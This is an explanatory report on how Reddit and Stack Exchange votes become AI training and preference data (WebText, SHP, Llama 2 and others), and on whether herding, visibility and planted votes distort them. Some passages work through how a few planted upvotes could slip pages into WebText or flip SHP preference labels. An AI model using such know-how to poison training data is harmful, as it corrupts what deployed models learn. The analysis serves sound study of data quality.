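# Do the online votes and text used to train AI reflect human preferences or early manipulation?

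## How could online votes fail to show what people prefer?

Many online forums let readers vote each other's posts up or down, and developers of AI systems have used the totals as evidence of what people like. In November 2021, a user of Reddit, a site divided into forums by topic, asked a cooking forum how to take apart ten pounds of raspberries, down to the individual seeds. Two replies appeared two seconds apart. One suggested an enzyme that breaks down cellulose and ended with 340 points, while the other was a remark about how raspberry stains fade and ended with 166. The *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset* (Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) records the pair as training material for AI, with the enzyme suggestion marked as the reply people preferred.

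A Reddit score is the number of upvotes minus the number of downvotes, plus one. Upvotes therefore exceeded downvotes by 339 for the enzyme reply and by 165 for the stains reply. These scores could have come about even if readers preferred the stains reply, because they don't show how many people saw each reply, what score was beside it when they voted, or whether every account belonged to a person with no stake in the result. In this case, readers may well have liked the enzyme reply about twice as much, since only that reply addresses the question and the two were posted two seconds apart, too close for either to have a real head start.

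### How a model learns from text and votes

A language model produces text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, using the tokens so far to assign probabilities to the next one. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. Lambert, who wrote a textbook and lecture course on the later stages of training, says pretraining uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, and estimates that laboratories gather ten to twenty times as much as they use. Much of this text comes from the web. Anthropic's 2026 description of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, for example, lists publicly available information from the internet among the training data. Because developers discard most of the text they gather, they want a quick way to judge which pages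 are worth keeping, and forum votes are one candidate.

A pretrained model only continues text. Given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", one model in Lambert's lectures supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. To turn a pretrained model into an assistant, developers first train it on examples of instructions and good responses, then use preference data, which records that one text was preferred to another. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they use this method because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and because people find it far easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. The chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative, so both may be wrong.

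People are too slow to judge everything a model produces during training. Developers therefore collect a limited number of comparisons (a hundred thousand, in the example that *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* uses) and train a second model to predict them. This is the reward model. It usually starts as a copy of a pretrained language model, with the last component, which gives a probability for each possible next token, swapped for one that gives a single number. That number is the reward, a prediction of how much people would like the text. The standard way to get from comparisons to rewards is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

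P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

If the two rewards are equal, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Training adjusts the rewards so that the recorded winners have a high predicted chance of winning. The developers then have the language model write answers, use the reward model to rate them, and adjust the language model towards higher ratings, with a penalty for changing it too much from its starting point. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

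Even where people state how strongly they prefer one answer, developers usually reduce the judgment to a winner and a loser before training, so 340 against 166 becomes "A over B". The circumstances of the choice are also lost, but their effects remain in the data. In *Lecture 8* of the course, Lambert points out that the single reward number combines helpfulness, honesty, tone and length with whatever the interface and the framing of the comparison nudged people towards. On a forum, the interface includes the order of the comments and the running score.

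The preference data for the most popular models comes mainly from paid workforces, but researchers still use forum votes as a supplementary source. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, assembled 317 million judgments on 2.8 million texts, including votes from Reddit and from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They call such judgments "found" rather than "elicited" because nobody asked the voters to compare anything. They defend using found judgments on the grounds that people learn the norms of a field in much the same way, by watching what it rewards. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the rewards follow from what members of the field value, and other things also influence votes on a forum.

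### What an undistorted vote would look like

To tell whether a score is distorted, we need some idea of what the undistorted score would be. A workable benchmark is independent judgment, the choice a person makes when all items are equally visible and other people's choices are hidden. In *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, Stoddard (2015) defines an article's quality as the score it would receive if every article were shown to the same number of randomly chosen users, who couldn't see current scores or comment counts. In *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, Liu, Wang and Lee (2025) ask how people would have voted if an answer had appeared elsewhere on the page, and how they would have voted if it had equal numbers of positive and negative votes.

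Other researchers directly created conditions in which people could not see what others had chosen. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) had one group of participants choose among unknown songs, showing them only the song and band names, and measured each song's quality by its share of that group's downloads. *GuessTheKarma* (Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues, 2018) used an online game that showed players two Reddit images side by side, without scores, and asked which they preferred. The game selected the pairs, so players could not seek out images they already cared about.

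When people judge independently, their mistakes point in different directions and tend to cancel out when averaged, which is the basis of the "wisdom of crowds". *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram, 2019) notes that using vote totals to measure quality relies on this independence, but that forum voters can see a good deal about what earlier voters thought. If the hundredth voter follows the first ten, that vote adds a full point to the total but little information.

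A reader deciding what to read seems right to consider other people's votes, because the approval of thousands is evidence about an answer, and ignoring it could lead to a worse judgment. But when one voter copies another, a developer who counts both votes counts the same evidence twice. Seeing others' approval may also change what a person likes, which is a harder problem. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave open whether such a change is temporary or permanent. If it lasts, the new preference is as real as the old one, but the forum helped produce the preference it was supposed to measure. Such a preference is called endogenous.

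The benchmark also has narrower limits. It reflects what people like, not what is true, and Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that the preferred reply in their data is not necessarily the more factual one. It also depends on the group, since Salganik and colleagues' measure reflects their participants' tastes as well as the songs. Finally, it works poorly for some material, such as discussion forums, which Stoddard leaves out because each new comment changes what people are voting on.

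### Where scores and preferences part

A person has to see a comment before voting for it. Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, write this as a product:

chance of a vote = visibility × appeal

An item's vote total depends on both its visibility, the chance that a person looks at it in its position on the page, and its appeal, the chance that someone who has looked at it votes for it. Stoddard observes that an article with five votes may have had five viewers or five hundred. The raspberry replies' totals of 340 and 166 are also ambiguous, even ignoring downvotes and the starting point. If 3,400 people saw the first reply and 1,660 saw the second, one viewer in ten upvoted each, so readers liked them equally. If 3,400 people saw both, readers liked the first about twice as much. If the first had more than about 2.05 times the audience of the second, readers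 preferred the second. The public record lacks the audience figures needed to tell which of these is true.

Position bias is the extra attention an item gets from its place on the page, which on a forum depends on earlier votes. When Stoddard collected his data in 2014, Reddit ordered the posts within a forum by the logarithm of their score (upvotes minus downvotes), less a deduction for age. Going from 1 point to 10 therefore raised a post as far as going from 10 to 100. The earliest votes added the most exposure per vote, and a few early downvotes could push a post far down the page before most of the community had a chance to judge it.

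Herding is a change in a person's own choice caused by seeing others' choices, and it can occur even when everyone sees every item. Dev and colleagues define it through a thought experiment in which two identical items start with different numbers of votes. Under herding, the one that starts ahead collects more upvotes afterwards. They describe a similar effect for authors, in which identical answers fare differently because one writer has a higher reputation. Hogg and Lerman distinguish two possible effects of a visible score, and the difference matters for training data. The score might only steer people towards items they would have liked anyway, in which case each vote still expresses what the voter thinks of the item, though the totals reflect unequal attention. Or it might change people's judgments, making them like an item more than they otherwise would.

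On a real forum, the two effects reinforce each other. A comment with early votes moves up, so more people see it, and they also see its high score. This is an example of cumulative advantage, in which early success brings more exposure or approval and so more success. It makes the causes hard to separate afterwards. Stack Exchange, for example, orders answers by default according to their votes so far, so position and score rise and fall together, as Dev and colleagues point out. All of this can happen even if every voter is real, unpaid and sincere.

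Someone with an interest in the result can also seed an item with planted votes, usually early, by using automated accounts or by recruiting and paying people. These votes add directly to the item's total, and a forum that later finds them can subtract them. Their indirect effect is harder to undo, because they may have raised the position and displayed score that real people saw when they voted. Those later votes are authentic, and they remain after the forum deletes the fake accounts.

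Planted text can distort votes even when none of the votes are fake. A company may pay for a comment that reads like a satisfied customer's, or an operator may have a language model write thousands of posts, and real readers then vote on them. Paid or coordinated activity that passes for the spontaneous opinion of ordinary users is called astroturfing. Readers who saw such a comment in isolation, with no score attached, might still approve of it, partly because they took the writer for a customer, so the benchmark of independent judgment is of limited use against astroturfing. Planted text can also affect a model without receiving any votes if it ends up among the pages used for pretraining.

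People who complain that bots have corrupted online opinion tend to treat unequal visibility, herding, planted votes and planted text as one problem. The first two are ordinary human behaviour, shaped by the design of the page. Bots can plant votes and text, but so can paid people, and plenty of automated posting has no manipulative purpose. Scores could therefore still be far from people's independent judgment after a forum removed every bot. They could also be fairly sound on a forum with many bots, if the bots mostly post things that nobody reads or votes on.

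Even if every vote were honest and independent, votes could misrepresent what readers prefer, because voters are a small share of readers and not a random sample of them. On Reddit only people with an account can vote, and Glenski and colleagues note that those who feel strongly about an item, for or against, are more drawn to rate it. Ethayarajh and colleagues also describe Reddit's users as disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries. If 10,000 people read a thread and the 500 who vote enjoy jokes more than the rest do, an accurate count of their votes will overstate how much the readers wanted jokes.

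An early vote, whether planted or due to chance, affects an AI system only if it changes the final score, the changed score alters a training label or the choice of pretraining text, and that in turn alters what the finished model does. The distortion can disappear at any of these steps. For example, a label records only which of two texts scored higher, so an inflated score produces a wrong label only when the inflation exceeds the gap that would otherwise separate the scores. Wrong labels that are unrelated to the content of the texts partly cancel out over many thousands of pairs. But if the errors follow some feature of the texts, as they would if quick jokes regularly collected the first votes, the reward model can learn to treat that feature as something people want.

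## How do forum votes and links become training data?

Developers can use votes at two points in training. They may use them to choose which web pages to pretrain a model on, as OpenAI did in 2019. The model then learns from the text of those pages, not from the votes. Developers may also train a reward model directly on votes by having it predict which of two replies scored higher, as researchers at Anthropic and Stanford did between 2021 and 2023.

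### Pages that two voters approved

OpenAI needed a large amount of readable text to train GPT-2, an early language model. Radford, Wu and colleagues explain in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contained too much unintelligible material and would have cost too much to sort by hand. They instead collected pages from Reddit links with at least 3 karma, Reddit's name for points from votes. This gave them 45 million links. After they extracted the text, removed duplicates and Wikipedia pages, and cleaned up the rest, they had slightly over 8 million documents. The dataset, which they named WebText, includes no links from after December 2017.

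A Reddit post starts with 1 point, so reaching 3 takes two more upvotes than downvotes. Someone could have gotten a page into WebText by posting the link from one account and upvoting it from two others, as long as Reddit counted those votes and nobody downvoted the post. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2, defends the threshold only as a rough sign that other users found a link interesting, whether because it was educational or funny.

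The low score threshold made it easy to plant pages in WebText, but it also protected the dataset from most distortions in scores. A page was included whether its link had 3 points or 30,000, so it didn't matter how much cumulative advantage had raised the higher score. The first few readers mattered much more, because a link that nobody noticed stayed at 1 point and its page was left out, even if the page was excellent.

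Developers have since used votes on a small set of texts to help choose among billions of web pages that have no votes themselves. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a benchmark for comparing methods of selecting pretraining text, used a simple classifier that learned which words and phrases distinguish good text from ordinary web text. Some of its examples of good text were machine-written instructions and answers from a collection called OpenHermes 2.5. The others were questions from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, each paired with its highest-voted answer. Random web pages served as the examples of ordinary text. The classifier then rated every page by how closely it resembled the good examples, and the developers kept the pages with the highest ratings.

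*Predictive Data Selection* (2025) lists the features that most raise this classifier's ratings. They include "Why" and "Answer:", but also "ELI5", the subreddit's abbreviation, and "Edit:", which forum users type when adding to a comment they have already posted. The classifier has learned some habits of the forum along with whatever makes an explanation good. The votes are unlikely to be the cause, since unpopular answers from the same subreddit would probably contain "ELI5" too. The choice of subreddit may matter more here than the choice of answers within it.

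The filter is still in use. *GneissWeb* (2025) uses it as one of two classifiers for rating pages, and *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) tested a classifier built on the same two sources. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) lists the filter among existing data-scoring methods and credits it with strong results.

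### Votes as practice for a reward model

Comparisons that people make specifically for training are expensive, and Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) looked for a way to need fewer of them in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They added a stage called preference model pretraining between ordinary pretraining and the final training of a reward model, which they call a preference model. The model first trains on millions of comparisons from public websites, then on the few thousand or tens of thousands that people made for training.

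For Stack Exchange, they gave each answer a score:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked accepted the answer

An answer with a negative vote count got a score of −1. For each question, two answers with different scores were sampled and the higher-scoring one was labelled better, which produced 5.8 million training pairs.

The logarithm makes the formula sensitive to single votes when an answer has few upvotes, but not when it has many. An answer with one upvote scores 1 and an answer with two scores 2, so one person can decide which is labeled better. But every answer with between 90 and 180 upvotes scores 7, and two such answers form a pair only if the asker accepted one of them. The formula sensibly ignores small differences between popular answers, but this does little for most of the site's material. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues,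 2025) found that most Stack Exchange replies get fewer than ten upvotes and many get none.

On Reddit, Askell and colleagues used a simpler rule. They paired comment threads that were identical except for the last comment, and labelled the one whose last comment had more upvotes as better. They removed deleted and bot comments and used only a list of subreddits they thought had the best material, which left 1.1 million training pairs. They don't describe checking which comment was posted first, so a comment could have more upvotes just because it had been on the page longer. Their third source, Wikipedia, involved no votes. They took edits that appeared to undo vandalism and labelled the restored text better than the vandalised text, which gave another 1.4 million pairs.

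The extra stage helped models with more than about a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and it helped more when 500 purpose-made comparisons followed it than when 5,000 did. Askell and colleagues also found that the model did better when this stage taught it only to attach the word "good" to the winner of each pair and "bad" to the loser, instead of teaching it the forum's ranking. With 500 final comparisons, this raised accuracy by about 5 points on average. Their explanation is that a ranking learned from a forum often differs from the ranking people want in the end, so the model has to unlearn it.

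Both findings suggest that later, better data can partly override flaws in the votes, although the experiments did not compare distorted votes with undistorted ones. Another test suggests that the votes were not the only source of the benefit. When the researchers replaced the losing Reddit comment in each pair with machine-written text, the practice stage helped more on two later tasks. Those tasks also contained machine-written text, which gave the replacement an advantage, but the result shows that a reward model can benefit from this stage without comparing two people's comments.

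### Why the later comment has to win

The *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset*, or SHP, is an attempt to deal with the head start that Askell and colleagues left in their Reddit data. It has 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits, ranging from 62,888 pairs in a forum for engineers to 3,041 in one for social science. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose large subreddits where people ask questions, where readers value a reply for its helpfulness, and where replies have some basis beyond personal experience. A pair enters the dataset if it meets all of these conditions:

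- The preferred comment has the higher score, and its author posted it no earlier than the other comment.
- The post is a text post, not a link to another page. It dates from before 2023, has no edits or adult content, and has a score of at least 10.
- Both comments reply directly to the post, and each has a score of at least 2, which takes one more upvote than downvotes.
- Neither comment comes from a moderator, a deleted account or the author of the post. The post doesn't come from a moderator or a deleted account either.

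They also collected no more than 50 comments from any post. (The numbered rules on the dataset's page give the timing condition the wrong way round, but the explanation, the data fields and the worked example there all have the later comment winning.)

SHP has the timing condition because an early comment usually has more time to collect votes. Suppose 1,000 people see an early comment and 600 see a later one, and one in ten upvotes each. The early comment gets 100 votes and the later one 60, although readers like them equally. Askell and colleagues' rule would label the early comment better, while SHP leaves the pair out. Now suppose the later comment gets 110 votes from its 600 viewers. About 18% of its viewers upvoted it, compared with 10% for the early comment, so labeling the later comment better is correct and, if anything, the vote totals understate the difference.

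In the raspberry example, the enzyme suggestion (340 points) appeared two seconds after the remark about stains (166 points), so the pair qualifies. If the scores had been reversed, SHP would have excluded the pair, even though the comparison would have been just as fair. The rule depends only on which comment came first, so a gap of two seconds counts the same as a gap of two days. SHP loses some good pairs this way, but that does less harm than including wrongly labeled ones.

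The rule assumes that fewer people saw the later comment, which isn't always true. If a few quick votes lift the later comment to the top of the page, 2,000 people might see it while 1,000 see the earlier one. If the later comment then gets 110 votes and the earlier one gets 100, SHP would record the later comment as preferred, even though only 5.5% of its viewers liked it, against 10% for the earlier comment. The timing condition removes the advantage of being posted first, but it doesn't correct for a lucky run of quick votes. It also doesn't prevent herding, because later voters can see both scores whichever comment came first.

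Under this rule, planted upvotes do more harm on the later comment in a pair than on the earlier one. If someone had given the stains remark 175 extra upvotes, it would have led by 341 to 340, but because it was the earlier comment, the pair would have dropped out of the dataset without producing a false label. If the enzyme suggestion, the later comment, had earned only 100 points from honest votes, the pair would not have qualified, and 67 planted votes would have been enough to make it qualify with the enzyme suggestion as the winner. In a quiet thread, far fewer votes are enough, because a later comment with 3 points beats an earlier one with 2.

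One boosted comment can also produce many labels. If a post has 50 eligible comments and somebody pushes the newest one to the top, that comment wins 49 pairs. These errors all favour the same text, so they don't cancel out as random errors would. Ethayarajh and colleagues advise developers to consider using only a few pairs from each post, and only pairs in which one score is at least twice the other. Their reasons are to get a stronger signal and to stop the model memorising particular posts, but this would also limit the damage from a single boosted comment. The raspberry pair narrowly meets the score requirement. With nine fewer points, the enzyme suggestion would have less than twice the other comment's score.

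The choice of posts also adds bias. Reddit makes it hard to retrieve more than the top 1,000 posts of a subreddit, so the researchers started with those and used Reddit's search to find up to 25 similar posts for each, collecting at most 7,500 posts per subreddit. Many of the labels therefore come from unusually popular threads. Most voters in a popular thread arrive after the comments have scores, so they probably have more opportunity to herd than voters in an ordinary thread.

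The timing condition may introduce its own bias, because the winning comment in each pair is always the later one. If later comments tend to be longer or to build on earlier ones, those features will appear among the winners more often than readers' preferences would justify.

The main limitation of SHP, which Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge, is that its labels may not match those they would get if users voted on each comment independently. They explain that Reddit scores are public and that a high score attracts further upvotes, citing a 2013 experiment by Muchnik and colleagues. They add that models trained on SHP may not carry over to settings where people vote without seeing the score.

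The labels are far from random. The larger of the team's two reward models, trained partly on SHP, picks the labelled winner in 72.8% of unseen pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. But this accuracy doesn't show how much of the pattern reflects taste. If early voters reward a certain kind of reply and everyone else follows them, the winners will be just as predictable from the text.

### How much current training depends on votes

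*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat model of that name, is the clearest record of forum votes being used to train a widely used model. It lists 2.9 million comparisons for training reward models. About 1.04 million came from Stack Exchange and 75,000 from SHP, so forum votes made up 38% of the list. Their weight in training was smaller because Meta prioritized 1.4 million comparisons that it had commissioned. Meta had used the public datasets to get started, and kept them because they did no visible harm and might stop the chat model from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

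Researchers have since built larger collections, including *SHP-2*, the successor to SHP. It has 4.8 million pairs from 70 subreddits and 59 Stack Exchange sites. Some of its labels depend on very few votes. In one pair, an academic asks what to tell an author who wants to know whether the academic reviewed their paper. One answer, with 2 points, says it is fine to tell the truth. The other, posted more than six hours later, recounts how the referee of a paper by Einstein kept his role secret. It has 5 points, so it is labeled the preferred answer.

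In *ComPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) built ComPRed, a dataset meant to capture how communities differ, with 1.37 million training pairs from 187 subreddits about politics, gender, finance, history and science. They kept SHP's timing condition, required the winner to have at least twice the loser's upvotes, and took at most five pairs from each thread. Telling a reward model which subreddit a pair came from raised its accuracy by 1.2 points for gender and 0.8 for politics, but only 0.1 for science. Some of the apparent noise in forum votes is therefore real disagreement between communities, though these figures suggest it is a fairly small part.

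Researchers also still use forum datasets for testing. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) evaluates a method of steering language models on 1,000 SHP examples. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses four SHP subreddits and measures success on them with a reward model that Ethayarajh and colleagues trained partly on SHP. If herding has distorted the votes, the distortion is in both the training data and the test, so a model that learned it would score better.

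Wang and colleagues, most of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen models, have made the most ambitious recent use of forum votes. They compared 800,000 pairs each from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora, another question-and-answer site. Training on these sources gave accuracies of 84.4%, 77.0% and 69.0%, respectively, on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. They then trained on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, labelling the answer with more net votes as better and counting the asker's acceptance as one extra vote. They mention no timing condition. Using the resulting model as the starting point for a reward model in Alibaba's internal training process raised scores on five in-house tests by 1 to 8 points. At least one major developer therefore still found forum votes useful in 2025, although the experiment doesn't show that the votes shaped a released product.

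As the number of pairs built from votes grew, the larger models got better at spotting flawed answers and at recognising correct ones in mathematics and programming, but they did not improve on tests of which answer people like more. Wang and colleagues suspect the tests are at fault, because the judges in some of them favour long and heavily formatted answers. Another possibility is that Stack Exchange users mostly vote for correct answers, which would make their votes a better guide to whether an answer is right than to how much people like it.

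Developers now have other ways to judge answers. Wang and colleagues report that automatic rules can check results accurately in mathematics and programming, so reward models remain indispensable mainly where no such rules exist. For preferences, Lambert describes a mixture of paid raters and AI feedback, in which a language model picks the better answer. He also says that preference data works best when the answers come from the model being trained or a close relative of it, so votes on comments written by people fit current methods poorly.

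Access to Reddit data has also changed. Kumar and colleagues used a copy from April 2023, which they call the last licensed public one, and SHP stops before 2023. Most Reddit votes in public datasets therefore predate the widespread use of chatbots and don't reflect anything bots have done to the site since. Newer data could reflect it, and Reddit now sells that data, having announced licensing agreements with Google in February 2024 and OpenAI in May 2024. A developer with a licence might train on the posts as ordinary text, look them up to answer users' questions, or turn the votes into labels. Neither Google nor OpenAI has published an account of whether it uses the votes as labels.

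Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully public human preference data and collection methods, and that the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown. Because developers have other sources of preference labels, forum votes are probably a minor source for the leading models. The votes may have more influence through filters that select pretraining text. Both conclusions are inferences from published research, and the developers of those models have not released the figures that would confirm them.

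## Does popularity track taste when people can see each other's choices?

A label made from votes is correct only if the more popular text is also the one people would have chosen on their own. Economists and sociologists have studied when this happens, mostly using songs and invented choices instead of forum comments. In their experiments, the best items usually became more popular than the worst, but much of the order in between depended on luck.

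### How sensible copying can mislead a crowd

A crowd can settle on the worse of two options even if everyone in it is honest and reasons perfectly. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) describe people who choose one after another. Each person has a private hint about which option is better and can see what earlier people chose, but not their hints. An information cascade starts when it makes sense for a person to copy the earlier choices regardless of their own hint.

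Suppose there are two answers, A and B, and A is better. Each person's hint is right two times in three, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

- The first person follows their hint, so they choose A with probability 2/3.
- The second person can work out the first person's hint from the choice. If their own hint agrees, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the two hints cancel out and they toss a coin.
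- If the first two people chose the same answer, the third copies them. Two matching choices put the odds at 5 to 2 in favour of that answer, and a single opposing hint, worth only 2 to 1, can't outweigh them.
- If the first two people chose different answers, the third learns nothing from them and is in the same position as the first.

The first person chooses B with probability 1/3. If so, the second person also chooses B with probability 2/3, either because their hint is wrong too (1/3) or because it is right and they lose the coin toss (another 1/3). The chance that both choose B is therefore 2/9. The chance that both choose A is 5/9, and in the remaining 2/9 of cases they split and the process starts again. A wrong cascade eventually forms with probability 2/9 ÷ (2/9 + 5/9) = 2/7, or about 29%.

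Somebody judging alone would be wrong 33% of the time, so a hundred people in a cascade do barely better than one. If 101 people with the same hints chose without seeing each other's choices, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand. A cascade loses nearly all of this information because people who copy others reveal nothing about their own hints. Cascades also start quickly. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that even with very weak hints, the chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is below 0.1%.

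Two planted choices of B at the start make a wrong cascade certain if later people take them as genuine. One planted choice raises the probability from 29% to 76%, because the second person then chooses B with probability 2/3, which starts the cascade. If they choose A instead, the process restarts with its usual 2/7 (29%) chance of ending in a wrong cascade.

Cascades are also easy to break because they rest on little evidence. Someone who is right three times in four would have good reason to reject an answer that a hundred people had chosen in a row, since only the first two choices contained information. New public evidence can break a cascade too. If people could see each other's hints as well as their choices, contrary hints would build up and eventually overturn a wrong consensus. On a forum, a reply explaining why an answer fails gives later readers this kind of information, but a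 downvote doesn't.

The 2/7 figure isn't an estimate for any real forum. In the model, everyone has to choose, knows the order of earlier choices, and would agree on which answer is better if they had the facts. Forum readers can leave without voting, see a total instead of a sequence, and may want different things from an answer. To find out how much influence matters when tastes differ, researchers needed to watch the same items become popular more than once.

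### The same songs in eight separate worlds

Salganik and colleagues tested this in the experiment now known as Music Lab. Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 people visited a website offering 48 songs by unknown bands. Most came from Bolt, a site popular with American teenagers and young adults. Visitors who clicked on a song heard it, gave it one to five stars, and could then download it.

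The website randomly assigned about a fifth of the visitors to an independent condition, where they saw only song and band names. It divided the rest among eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. Because the worlds had the same songs and similar people, any difference between them beyond sampling variation had to come from people responding to earlier choices.

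Salganik and colleagues took some care to find unknown bands, for example by excluding any that had played in more than ten American states or had 30,000 or more hits on their web page. They also asked participants about three similar bands that had narrowly missed inclusion and one that didn't exist. They report that 14% of participants had "heard of" the invented band, compared with about 11% for two of the real ones, so the real bands were probably just as unfamiliar.

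There were two experiments, each with its own independent condition and eight worlds. In the first, 7,149 people each saw the songs in a different random order, in a grid of 16 rows and three columns. In the second, 7,192 people saw the songs in a single column, with the most downloaded song at the top in the eight worlds and a random order in the independent condition. The first experiment therefore tests the effect of visible download counts alone, while the second tests the combined effect of visible counts and position.

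Salganik and colleagues measured a song's success by its share of all downloads in its world. To measure inequality they used the Gini coefficient, which economists also use for incomes:

Gini = (sum of |share of song i − share of song j| over every i and j) / (2 × number of songs)

It is 0 if all songs have equal shares and approaches 1 if one song takes everything. Their measure of unpredictability is the difference in a song's share between two worlds, averaged over all pairs of worlds and then over all songs. For the independent condition, they repeatedly split the participants into two random halves and compared those. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, list the average results:

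| Layout | What participants saw | Inequality (Gini) | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Names only | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Grid | Names and download counts | 0.35 | 0.008 |
| List | Names only, random order | 0.20 | 0.004 |
| List | Names and download counts, most popular first | 0.51 | 0.0127 |

The average song had a share of 1/48, or 2.1%. In the ranked list, a song's share typically differed by 1.3 percentage points from one world to another, more than half the average share. Between two groups of independent listeners, chance differences were only 0.4 points.

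Inequality was higher in every list world than in any grid world. In *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, Salganik and Watts (2009) report inequality of 0.28 to 0.42 in the eight grid worlds and 0.45 to 0.56 in the eight list worlds. The evidence that the list made success less predictable than the grid did is weaker. Unpredictability was about 50% higher with the list, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

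Visible download counts strongly affected what people listened to. In the grid, participants had about a 20% chance of trying the most downloaded song and a 7% chance of trying one of average popularity. In the ranked list, those chances were almost 50% and about 5%. Most people tried very few songs (the median was one), so a song outside the top few positions had little chance of being heard and liked.

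Success still depended partly on taste. The songs that did best in the independent condition rarely did badly in any world, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The middling songs varied most in rank, while the best songs varied most in their share of downloads, because a good song could end up moderately popular or become a runaway hit.

If forum votes behave the same way, a training label is most trustworthy when one reply is excellent and the other is poor, and least trustworthy when both are decent, which is when a developer would most like to know what people prefer. The gap between two scores may also be a poor measure of how much better one reply is, because visible counts and ranking widened the gaps between songs that independent listeners had rated much more evenly.

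Averaging over several worlds removes much of the luck. Salganik and Watts found that each song's average rank over the eight grid worlds correlated at 0.93 with its average rank over the eight list worlds. Changing the layout made the most popular songs much more popular but had little effect on which songs tended to win. Salganik and Watts speculate that an average over thousands of worlds would be strongly related to the songs' appeal. A forum thread happens only once, so a single comment's score can't be averaged this way, although luck unrelated to the text still partly cancels out across many threads.

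The results don't depend on teenagers' tastes. Salganik and Watts repeated the list experiment with 2,930 people who were mostly older and more international, and songs' success was again more unequal and less predictable when people could see download counts. The new participants liked different songs. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier list worlds, but came fifth and sixth in the two new ones. The new participants also listened to about twice as many songs each, and success seemed somewhat more predictable than in the earlier experiment. Salganik and Watts suspect that the extra listening kept good songs from going unnoticed.

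### Did popularity change what people liked?

The download counts could have steered people's attention, changed their judgments, or both. Krumme and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that the counts affected only which songs people tried, not whether they downloaded a song they had heard.

They tested this account with a simulation based on a Pólya urn. In the simplest version of the urn, someone draws a ball at random from a container with one red and one blue ball, then puts it back with another ball of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the next draw is twice as likely to be red as blue, so early luck has lasting effects. In the Music Lab version, each download is like an extra ball for that song, but a song gets one only if the person who tries it also decides to download it. Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring and Optimizing Cultural Markets*,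 write out the formula for the first step:

chance of trying song i = vᵢ(αAᵢ + Dᵢ) / sum of vⱼ(αAⱼ + Dⱼ) over all songs j

Here v is the visibility of the song's position, A is the appeal of its name, and D is its number of downloads so far. α is the same for every song and sets how much names count compared with downloads, so a smaller α means stronger influence. In the second step, the person downloads the song with probability q, its quality, which doesn't depend on D. Each download raises D by one. To simulate the independent condition, the researchers leave D out of the formula.

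Krumme and colleagues got the best match with α at 900 for the grid and 200 for the list. They measure a song's appeal by its share of the clicks in the independent condition, so the average appeal of the 48 songs is 1/48. In the list, an average song's name therefore attracts listeners as much as about four downloads would (200/48). If two such songs are equally visible and one has four downloads while the other has none, people are about twice as likely to try the first. In the grid, the name attracts listeners as much as about 19 downloads would, so the same lead makes people only about 20% more likely to try the first song. These figures don't include the further advantage that popular songs get in the list from being placed near the top.

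The simulation produced a Gini coefficient of 0.52 for the list worlds, against 0.51 in the experiment, and 0.40 for the grid worlds, against 0.35. Its unpredictability figures, 0.012 for the list and 0.0072 for the grid, were also close to the experiment's. Krumme and colleagues chose α, the single adjustable number for each layout, to fit these results, so some agreement was inevitable. Still, the simulation reproduced both measures fairly well without assuming that seeing other people's choices changed what participants liked.

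Their more direct evidence is less convincing. In the independent condition of the list experiment, how often people clicked on a song was almost unrelated to the share of listeners who downloaded it. This shows that an attractive name doesn't make people like a song. But nobody in that condition could see download counts, so it doesn't show that counts have no effect on liking.

Figures from Salganik and Watts are consistent with popularity making people slightly more likely to download a song they heard. In the original list experiment, people who could see download counts downloaded 40% of the songs they heard, compared with 38% for those who couldn't. In the repeat with older participants, the figures were 19% and 14%. The difference may instead have arisen because popular songs were better on average and people who saw the counts heard more of them. The overall rates can't separate the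 two explanations.

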